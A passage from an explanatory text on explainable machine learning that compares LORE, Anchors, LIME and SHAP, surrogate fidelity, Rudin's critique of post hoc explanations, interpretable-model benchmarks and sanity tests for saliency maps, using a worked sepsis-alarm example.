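where *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. This rewards close neighbours that get the same decision as *x* and penalises exact copies of *x*. The other run rewards a different decision instead. Together they supply a balanced set of about 1,000 neighbours, and LORE fits a decision tree to the black box's decisions on them.

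LORE's explanation consists of a rule and a set of counterfactual rules. The rule is the path that the case takes through the tree. The counterfactual rules are the paths to the opposite decision that break the fewest of the conditions the case satisfies. For the sepsis patient, a good tree tests for fever and then for low blood pressure. The rule is "fever and low blood pressure, so alarm". The counterfactual rules are "no fever, so no alarm" and "fever but normal blood pressure, so no alarm". LORE reports both counterfactual rules because each breaks one condition.

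Poorly chosen neighbours would make this result wrong. If distance is the share of inputs changed, the fittest neighbour with an alarm is the younger patient with both signs, who scores 1.67, while the patient's own copies score only 1. The fittest neighbours without an alarm are the two patients over 70 who have one sign each. If the search kept only these three, age would separate the two groups perfectly, and the tree would learn "alarm if 70 or under". That rule is wrong even for the patient being explained, who is over 70 and has an alarm. Real cases should be less prone to this error, because random changes keep other patients in the population and models with many continuous inputs have many more near neighbours. But the search can still choose neighbours that make an irrelevant input look decisive.

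In tests on census, credit and reoffending data, LORE's tree agreed with the black box about the case being explained 96 per cent of the time. Its fidelity on the neighbours was 0.993, though those cases were used to train the tree. When Guidotti and colleagues altered a case as a counterfactual rule prescribed, the black box gave the tree's predicted decision only 59 per cent of the time. The alternatives they tried scored 50 per cent or less. A patient or loan applicant who acted on such a rule would often get the same decision as before, so it makes sense to run each altered case through the black box before showing anyone the rule.

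When the black box was a random forest, LORE's copy matched its decision about the case more often than LIME's did in all three datasets, for example 94 per cent against 83 per cent on the reoffending data. When it was a neural network, LIME's copy matched more often in two of the three.

### Anchors: a rule with a precision guarantee

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, saw it as a weakness that LIME's explanations don't make clear which other cases they cover. A reader who learns that the word "not" made one review look positive may wrongly expect it to do so in other reviews. Their paper *Anchors* (2018) proposes explanations that state where they apply. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and under which the black box nearly always gives the same output, whatever the other inputs are.

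A candidate rule's precision is the share of perturbations that get the same black-box output as the case, among those that satisfy the rule. Its coverage is the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule. If the eight sepsis patients are equally likely, the candidate rules for the patient with all three signs have the following precision and coverage.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
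| Over 70 | 25% | 50% |
| Fever | 50% | 50% |
| Low blood pressure | 50% | 50% |
| Fever and low blood pressure | 100% | 25% |
| All three | 100% | 12.5% |

The method searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold *τ*. With *τ* at 95 per cent, the anchor is "fever and low blood pressure". The rule leaves out age because including it would halve the coverage without improving precision.

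With many inputs an explainer can't test every perturbation, so it estimates precision by sampling. The guarantee is

Pr(precision ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

and Ribeiro and colleagues set *δ* to 0.05. The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates and directs further queries to those it cannot yet tell apart. The standard software takes a shortcut for text: according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), it looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, since short rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules.

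The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the perturbations. On a ward where 96 per cent of patients have a fever, whatever their blood pressure, the rule "low blood pressure" has a precision of 96 per cent. It passes the threshold and covers more patients than the rule with both signs, so it becomes the anchor. The explanation then omits fever, even though the alarm never sounds without it. On another ward where fever is less common, the rule could fail most of the time.

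Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students, who could also answer "I don't know", could predict a model's behaviour on new cases. On a model of people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68 per cent of the time after one LIME explanation and 55 per cent after none. They took less than half as long as the LIME group but answered only 43 per cent of the questions, against 89 per cent with LIME, so anchors seem most useful for teaching people when not to guess. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally precise on the income model, at 87 and 90 per cent. On a model of reoffending, students were right 98 per cent of the time after one explanation of either kind. After a second explanation, precision fell to 73 per cent with LIME but only to 96 per cent with anchors.

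Anchors are least useful close to a decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose income was predicted to be above the threshold with a probability of 0.57. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race and occupation, because almost any change to his data reversed the prediction. Such a rule is precise but applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases. Anchors can also vary between runs. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same cases ten times and compared the inputs used in the rules. For one credit risk model, the average overlap was 0.32 for Anchors and 0.82 for LORE, where 1 means identical inputs.

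### Agreement near the target

A local surrogate can agree with the black box across a neighbourhood but approximate it poorly at the centre, the case being explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, then picked 50 locations where the network's output was almost exactly 0.5. He drew 3,000 random perturbations around each location to fit a logistic surrogate (a simple model that outputs probabilities) and another 4,500 to test it.

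The test uses the average squared difference *D* between the two models' probabilities. Target-Model Skill compares this with the result for a reference predictor *r*:

TMS = 1 − *D*(*c*, *b*) / *D*(*r*, *b*)

Burger's reference always predicts the black box's average output in the neighbourhood. A score of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the black box, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse.

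| Distance from the target | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the target, the typical gap between the two probabilities was about 0.33. The score for the whole neighbourhood hides this gap because fewer than one in twenty test points were that close. Burger chose hard cases that lay on the boundary itself and gave nearby points no extra weight when fitting the surrogates, so LIME with a narrow kernel might do better. The result still shows why a single fidelity score is not enough to judge a local explanation.

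In the sepsis alarm example, the equal-weight copy has a squared error of 0.01 for every patient. Always predicting the average risk of 0.35 gives an average squared error of 0.0725, so the copy's overall skill score is 1 − 0.01/0.0725, or about 0.86. For patients with fever alone, whose true risk is 0.30, the constant prediction is off by 0.05 and the copy is off by 0.10, which gives the copy a skill score of −3 for this group.

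### Impossible perturbations and real neighbours

Burger next checked whether the perturbations were physically possible. He used five numerical inputs from American census records and made 5,000 perturbations around each of 250 people by adding random noise from a bell curve. About 73 per cent broke a physical constraint, mostly by giving someone a negative capital gain or loss. Both values are zero for most people, and noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Drug doses in a hospital record would have much the same problem, since most patients receive none of any given drug.

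Preserving the correlations between inputs left the rate of impossible cases at 73 per cent, though it made combinations that are possible but very unusual less common. For the radius and perimeter of breast tumours, which are almost perfectly correlated, independent noise produced unusual pairs 66 per cent of the time and correlated noise 12 per cent. The rate of impossible cases depends heavily on the inputs. With LIME's own sampler and six census inputs that left out capital gains and losses, only 0.2 per cent of perturbations were physically impossible.

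One remedy is to resample real people's records instead of generating artificial ones. Samples drawn from the 150 nearest training records broke none of the constraints. In a third experiment, Burger fitted LIME's linear model to such samples around 250 people and compared it with the same kind of model fitted to samples from LIME's own sampler. On nearby real records, squared disagreement with the black box was 0.0064 for the resampled version and 0.0172 for the standard one. The most important input differed between the two models for 90 per cent of people. Testing on nearby real records somewhat favours resampling, which draws on the same kind of data, and the two samplers differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference.

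A more controlled comparison started from the same real neighbours and shuffled some or all of their values between people, which breaks the links between inputs. The top-ranked input changed for 16 to 20 per cent of people, although disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Even a fresh draw from the same 150 records, without shuffling, changed the top input for 8 per cent. As with global surrogates, a doctor can't use a good fidelity score to decide which of two explanations to believe, so it helps to repeat the explanation and see how much it changes.

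An explainer that uses real cases as neighbours needs access to the records, which an outsider who can only query the black box may not have. Visani and colleagues warn that an earlier method using only training cases is stable but may copy the black box badly where those cases are few, as they are around a patient with a rare illness. For images, *GANchors* (2019) uses generative models to make realistic pictures for Anchors, which originally pasted part of one photograph over another. The explanation then also depends on how well the generative model has learned what real images look like.

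Resampling also keeps together features that occur together in the data, as conditional Shapley values do. On the hospital log where fever and age over 70 always coincide, LIME's penalised regression with equal weights would split the 0.40 for fever into about 0.20 for fever and 0.20 for age. An unrestricted sampler would avoid this split but could produce unrealistic inputs. Burger accepts that such inputs can be legitimate for probing hypothetical changes, provided the explanation states that aim.

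## How attaching an explainer differs from replicating the model

For the sepsis patient with all three signs, the Shapley values against the all-zero baseline are 0.40 for fever and 0.30 for low blood pressure. The equal-weight LIME copy has the same two numbers as coefficients. The Shapley values divide up the difference between this patient's score and the baseline score, while the LIME copy uses its coefficients to predict a score for every patient, so it can be wrong about patients the Shapley values do not cover.

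### Four questions

Four questions separate an attached explainer from a surrogate.

| Question | Explainer attached to the alarm | Surrogate of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Can it make the decision itself? | No. Shares of 0.40 and 0.30 do not determine what should happen to the next patient. | Yes. The rule "alarm if low blood pressure" gives an answer for anyone. |
| How much does it cover? | One aspect, such as each input's share of a score | The whole function, or the function near one case |
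| When is it wrong? | When it misreports that aspect | When its output differs from the alarm's |
| Who decides in use? | The alarm | The alarm, unless the hospital installs the surrogate instead |

The question about error matters most in practice because it determines how to test an explanation. An explainer that gives age a share of 0.10 against the all-zero baseline is wrong, since the correct share is zero. An explainer that gets all the shares right but omits the interaction between the two signs is incomplete but not wrong. A surrogate that omits the interaction, however, gives some patients the wrong score.

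Surveys differ in how they separate attached explainers from surrogate models. Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish helper models that fully mimic the black box from those that approximate only one aspect of it, such as the contribution of each input. They call both kinds surrogates because they often find them hard to tell apart. For example, CA-ILP, a method in their survey, trains small models to pick out recognisable features from the inner layers of an image classifier, then learns logical rules that use those features. The rules can classify images, as a surrogate does, but they cannot run without the classifier because their inputs come from its inner layers.

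Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, conflates the two kinds in another way. She writes that an explanatory algorithm "does not make predictions" and, in the same sentence, that it presents a readable model that partly mimics the black box. But a readable model such as a decision tree does make predictions. Her description makes sense if it refers to how the models are used, since the hospital acts on the black box's prediction even though the tree could also classify the patient.

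### Copying outputs and copying the process

Two programs can agree on every patient and still compute their answers differently. The hospital's formula starts from a low risk and adds to it for each sign the patient has:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20*F* + 0.10*L* + 0.40*FL*

Another programmer might start from the highest risk and subtract for each sign the patient lacks:

risk = 0.80 − 0.60(1 − *F*) − 0.50(1 − *L*) + 0.40(1 − *F*)(1 − *L*)

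Multiplying out the second formula gives the first, so the two give the same output for all eight patients and have identical gradients. An outsider could not tell which formula the hospital runs, even with unlimited queries about complete records.

The two formulas can give different results when a measurement is missing. Suppose a nurse has not yet taken the temperature of a patient with low blood pressure, and the software skips every term that contains a missing input. The first formula gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and the alarm does not go off. The second gives 0.80, and the alarm goes off. A surrogate's perfect fidelity on complete records would not have revealed this difference.

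A missing temperature can be treated as another input, which the explainer should have tested. But nobody can test every condition in advance, and knowing the model's process helps to predict what will happen in untested conditions. A process can be described at different levels of detail. For most purposes, it is the same process whether the hospital runs the first formula on a computer or works it out on paper. A claim that an explanation matches the black box's reasoning is therefore clear only if it specifies what should match, such as the inputs used, the intermediate quantities or the order of the steps.

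Post hoc methods mostly copy outputs, but they can still reveal something about the process that produced them. When fever and age coincided in the hospital's log, 16 rules fitted the records, and each well-chosen query ruled out some of them. Hatherley and colleagues, setting out the critics' case, write that any match between a post hoc explanation and the black box's reasoning is a matter of chance. That claim is too strong, because varied queries can rule out many possible processes, although they cannot always leave just one.

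### LIME and SHAP as linear equations

LIME builds a surrogate model, but people often use it as an attached explainer. A bar chart of its coefficients leaves out the constant term, so a doctor cannot use the chart to calculate the surrogate's prediction and compare it with the black box's alarm. It is still fair to judge LIME by how well its equation matches the black box near the case being explained, because the software fits the equation for that purpose.

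KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that needs only query access, also fits a weighted linear equation, even though SHAP looks like an attached explainer. Each data point is the baseline with some inputs replaced by the patient's values. The equation must match the black box exactly for the baseline and for the patient, and as closely as possible for the mixtures in between. KernelSHAP's weights make the best-fitting coefficients equal to the Shapley values. With three inputs, the six mixtures all have the same weight, and the equation for the sepsis patient is 0.10 + 0.40*F* + 0.30*L*. The equal-weight LIME copy is 0.40*F* + 0.30*L*.

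| Patient | True risk | LIME equation | SHAP equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Fever only | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both signs | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The SHAP equation copies the alarm less accurately than the LIME equation. Its squared errors across the eight patients add up to 0.16, against 0.08 for LIME, and at the threshold of 0.5 it would set off the alarm for fever alone, while the LIME equation reproduces every alarm. The poor prediction for fever alone does not make the SHAP explanation wrong, because the share of 0.40 is an average effect and is exact for this baseline. SHAP therefore belongs with the attached explainers even when software calculates it by fitting a model.

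### Surrogates that take over from the black box

Suppose the hospital replaces its formula with the surrogate rule "alarm if low blood pressure". In the log of 1,000 patients, the rule gave an alarm for 50 people for whom the formula did not, all with low blood pressure and no fever. For those patients, the rule was a wrong explanation of the formula. After the replacement, the same 50 patients would set off real alarms, and the rule would correctly explain each one.

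The rule is now an interpretable model itself, so it should be judged by its accuracy rather than its fidelity to the old formula. High fidelity still limits how far its accuracy can differ from the formula's. If two yes-or-no models disagree on 5 per cent of a group of patients, their accuracies on that group can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The rule could still be a bad replacement if none of the 50 extra patients it flags had sepsis, because staff would answer 150 alarms instead of 100 and catch no additional cases. A hospital that replaces a model with its surrogate should check the surrogate against patients' outcomes, as it would any new model.

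### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "striped" or "yellow belly", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. To build the post hoc version, developers take a trained network, freeze the part that turns an image into activations (the network's internal numbers), and add a layer of concept scores and a new final classifier.

The result can make decisions as well as explain them, but it is not an independent copy because it reuses most of the original network. It can agree with the original on every image and still mislead people if its scores do not measure the concepts they are named after.

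For example, suppose the sepsis alarm uses a concept layer that gives each patient two scores, labelled "fever" and "low blood pressure", but the scores are actually *F* + *L* and *F* − *L*. A classifier trained on them can learn "alarm if the first score is 2" and get every patient right. Someone who trusted the labels would apply the rule "alarm if both scores are 1". That rule misses patients with both signs, whose scores are 2 and 0, and triggers the alarm for patients with fever alone, whose scores are 1 and 1.

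In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. On a standard set of photographs, layers of random "concepts" gave nearly the same accuracy as equally large layers built from real concept lists. They argue that enough random combinations of the activations preserve the information in them, so the final classifier can recover the original activations without using the concepts' supposed meanings.

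They then tested several methods on artificial pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared each model's learned final classifier with one that used the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes.

| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with the learned classifier | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
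| Task pictures, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Very different pictures, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task pictures, labels from an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so the last model's concept scores were almost useless to anyone who took their names literally. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training. The object detector, trained on natural photographs, made consistent mistakes on the artificial shapes, and the concept layer learned them. The experiment used simple pictures, and real concepts are harder to check, but it shows that a model's accuracy on the task does not prove that its named concepts mean what they appear to mean.

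Explainers for language models can also be either surrogates or attached explainers. Some researchers replace parts of a language model with layers whose units are easier to read, then run the modified network. Because this network can produce text, it is a surrogate, and it fails when its text differs from the original's. Others train a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. The second model cannot do the first one's work, so it is an attached explainer regardless of its size. It fails when its descriptions misreport what the activations represent, and fluent wording is not evidence for or against their accuracy.

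### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". Her argument has five steps.

1. An explanation is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If it were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
3. People would then need only the explanation, and the original model would have been interpretable all along.
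4. Since they do need the black box, the explanation must be inaccurate for some inputs.
5. If nobody can know whether a given explanation is correct, nobody can trust the explanations, or the black box either.

She illustrates the last step with a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, which in her view is enough to undermine trust in all of them.

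The opening premise applies to surrogates but not to attached explainers, which can give a true but incomplete account of a model. For example, "Without the fever, this alarm would not have gone off" is true of the sepsis patient, even though it falls far short of replicating the alarm.

Rudin also objects that explanations like this may leave out so much that they make no sense. In her example, a network's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network was sensitive to, but neither explains why it chose the dog label. She adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

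**Exact but simpler equivalents.** An explanation that matches all of a model's outputs need not be equal to the model, because it can reach those outputs by a different process. For example, the rule "alarm if fever and low blood pressure" reproduces every decision of the sepsis alarm, but it is shorter than the alarm's formula and doesn't calculate a risk. Similarly, the smallest tree that gives the same outputs as a random forest works differently from the forest.

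Rudin could accept this and tell the hospital to replace the formula with the simple rule. That is good advice for a hospital, but a patient or an outside auditor cannot replace the hospital's alarm, and an exact copy would still be useful to them. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS, according to its documentation, would be an interpretable model if Northpointe did not keep it secret. If a model is a black box only because it is secret, an explanation could be both completely right and worth having. Her argument is stronger against explanations of complicated models, where an exact copy may be too large to read.

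People may still know where an imperfect surrogate fails. The rule "alarm if low blood pressure" makes all its errors on patients with low blood pressure, so staff can rely on it for everyone else. Anyone who sees the outputs of both the surrogate and the original model for a patient can discard the surrogate's explanation if they disagree. In Rudin's example, a hospital could find the tenth of cases where the two models disagree by running both.

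This check cannot detect a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason, so Rudin's criticism is hard to answer on this point. Just as age could stand in for fever in the hospital's log, race could stand in for age and criminal history in a surrogate of a model that predicts reoffending. A defendant might then hear that the model predicted an arrest because he is Black, although the model never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would help because it doesn't imply that they show how the black box works.

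Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists gain understanding from models and idealisations that are literally false. He concludes that the devices people use to understand black boxes need not represent them truthfully either. In physics, for example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it is useful for gases at low pressure.

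But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, and they do not use it for a gas that is about to condense. Similarly, a surrogate's errors are tolerable only if its users know where it breaks down. The low-pressure rule meets that condition on the hospital's log, but a LIME chart without a stated neighbourhood does not.

Rudin's final inference, that a black box is untrustworthy if its explanation is faulty, does not follow either. A hospital can compare the alarm's outputs with what happened to patients, and a bad surrogate does not change the result of that comparison. A bad surrogate may remove one reason for trusting the alarm, but there can be others.

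### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

If an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, there is little reason to settle for a post hoc explanation, even a good one. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests, where she finds complex and simple models often perform about equally.

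One of Rudin's examples is a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box approaches.

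She also gives a reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available, and if it contains many different models, some of them are probably simple. For the eight sepsis patients used earlier to compare accuracy and fidelity, there are 256 possible yes-or-no rules. Nine of them make at most one error, including "fever", "fever and low blood pressure" and "fever and over 70". With real data nobody can list every model, so the argument makes a simple and accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one.

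Several comparisons support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, a benchmark from July 2026, compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of additive model, had the best average rank at 2.75, ahead of the black-box boosted-tree methods LightGBM (2.80) and XGBoost (3.20). *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two other studies. In one, which covered 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than black boxes. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over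 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining predictive power matters depends on what the model is used for.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose its 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates. They rate each method with Elo scores, as in chess, and fix a default random forest at 1,000. A method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for each loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in autumn 2026.

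| Method | Elo on 38 classification datasets | Elo on 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best method (a foundation model in both cases) | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear models | 1,070 | 435 |

Regression means predicting a number instead of a category. The foundation models are large pretrained networks, like TabPFN, that make predictions on a new table without further training. The last three rows show each method at its best, after tuning and combining several versions, so even the EBM score comes from a combination that is harder to interpret than a single EBM.

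By these scores, XGBoost should beat EBM on about 59 per cent of classification datasets and 84 per cent of regression datasets. The best foundation models should beat EBM almost every time. Elo ignores the size of each win, but the leaderboard also estimates how much of a method's error the best method on each dataset would remove. For classification, that share is 22 per cent for EBM, 20 per cent for XGBoost and 4 per cent for the leading foundation model. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the black boxes she was writing about, at least for classification, but it looks weaker against the newest ones. She measured the Rashomon set from the accuracy of boosted trees, and when a more accurate model becomes the benchmark, some interpretable models are no longer accurate enough to belong to the set.

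The loss in accuracy also depends on what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) separates models that a person can work through as a whole, such as small decision trees, from those a person can understand only one part at a time, such as EBMs. In the July 2026 benchmark, the average EBM had a complexity score of 3,273, so a doctor could inspect its curve for blood pressure but could not keep the whole model in mind. The two compact rule-based models that the paper proposes were easier to read, but they trailed the leading methods by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC, the probability that a model scores a positive case above a negative one.

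Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their results don't show how the two compare in accuracy. They did find that methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using F1 scores averaged over the classes. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.716 and the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored 0.701. On another, the scores were 0.638 and 0.448. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.634 on the second dataset, so much of the gap there came from the choice of interpretable model.

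Benchmarks may understate the value of interpretability because they keep the data fixed. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Simple models also give people fewer chances to make mistakes entering data. If staff mistype 1 per cent of answers, a score with 130 inputs will have at least one wrong input for about 73 per cent of people, compared with 3 per cent for a score with three.

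Rudin proposes that organisations selling black boxes for high-stakes decisions at least be required to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of model varies so much across datasets that a hospital needs this comparison for its own patients before it can judge whether a black box is worth explaining.

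## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A hospital that keeps a black-box model needs to know whether explanations of the model are true. The easiest check is to ask doctors whether an explanation makes sense, but this only measures plausibility. A plausible explanation can be false, such as one that attributes a sepsis alarm to the patient's old age when the model relied on something else. A true explanation can also look absurd. If a model for reading X-rays relied on a label that one hospital puts on its images, a faithful heat map would highlight the label. A developer who chose the explanation method with the most sensible-looking maps would tend to reject the one that revealed this fault.

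In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps of an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions between light and dark. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembled some of the heat maps and could even mark the parts of the image that seemed relevant to the label.

Checking that a surrogate's outputs match the black box's is a stricter test, but two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and 8.0 per cent had none of the three in common. For 200 people whom a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression put in the same income class, the top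 three differed in 99.5 per cent of cases. A linear surrogate that agrees with a boosted-tree model about a patient could therefore still give that patient the wrong reasons, although a surrogate fitted to the black box's scores may do better than these models, which learned the task separately.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is true of the model. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random "concepts" classified images almost as well as real ones, and they propose checking the concepts directly. One of their checks is to train a simple classifier to distinguish the images used to teach the model its concepts from the images it will be used on. If the classifier can do this easily, the concept scores are probably unreliable.

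### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the first, they made a heat map, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and also one at a time. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels.

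Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, whichever layers they chose. The maps did change when the model was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled many of the model's layers, but the signs of the scores became random almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero whatever the weights are.

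The sepsis alarm shows the same effect. Suppose a 60-year-old patient has fever and low blood pressure, and scrambling the weights produces the formula 0.06*F* + 0.05*L* + 0.40*A*.

| Method | Original alarm (fever, low pressure, age) | Scrambled alarm (fever, low pressure, age) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.60, 0.50, 0 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.40 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60, 0.50, 0 | 0.06, 0.05, 0 |
| Gradient × input, rescaled so that the largest score is 1 | 1, 0.83, 0 | 1, 0.83, 0 |

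The plain gradient shows that the scrambled alarm depends mainly on age. But the product of gradient and input looks the same for both alarms after rescaling, which is common when software draws a heat map.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A program that printed the network's weights as coloured dots would pass without explaining the network's predictions. A map that fails can't show what the network learned, although Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that it might still reflect the network's architecture.

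*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also vary with how researchers randomise the weights. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing, which is fair if the signs of the attributions count but doubtful if a reader sees only the outline in the map. They found no published randomisation results for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, and they treat each result as specific to the implementation and dataset tested. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer kind of image classifier, whose maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised.

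### Removing and restoring inputs

A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds those inputs in the same order. The two tests give these risks for the sepsis patient with all three signs:

| Ranking under test | Risk after removing one, two and three inputs | Risk after adding one, two and three inputs |
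|---|---|---|
| Fever, low blood pressure, age | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Low blood pressure, fever, age | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Age, fever, low blood pressure | 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 |

Both tests correctly give a low score to the ranking that puts age first. They would work less well if either sign alone were enough to set off the alarm. The alarm would then still sound after the fever was removed from a patient with both signs, so an explanation that correctly named fever would look wrong.

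Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which uses the values of an explanation's scores as well as their order. It is the average squared difference between the drop in output predicted from the scores and the actual drop, over a chosen set of changes to the input. The choice of changes can determine which explanation has the lowest infidelity.

| Change to the patient | Actual drop in risk | Drop predicted by Shapley shares | Drop predicted by gradients |
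|---|---|---|---|
| Remove fever | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Remove low blood pressure | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Remove both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

A tester will prefer the gradients if they remove one sign at a time, but the Shapley shares if they remove both together.

A tester can simply remove a yes-or-no input, but removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else. If the tester paints the pixels grey, the output may fall because the model has lost information or because its training images contained no grey patches. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to distinguish these causes. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Because the new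 model was trained on images with grey patches, a larger loss of accuracy than random removals cause suggests that the removed pixels carried information.

However, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out, the measured accuracy depends on the retrained model's parameters, not the original's. In the hospital log where fever and age over 70 always coincide, a model retrained without fever would use age instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would rate fever as unimportant, although the alarm relies on it. The 2018 paper acknowledges that redundant inputs can have this effect. Retraining is also impossible for an outsider who can only query the model.

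Testers therefore have to choose between testing the right model on strange inputs and testing a different model on familiar ones.

### Planting a fault

Another way to test an explainer is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the explainer reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it switch more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched.

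They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. These are the scores for the tag on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tag in image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
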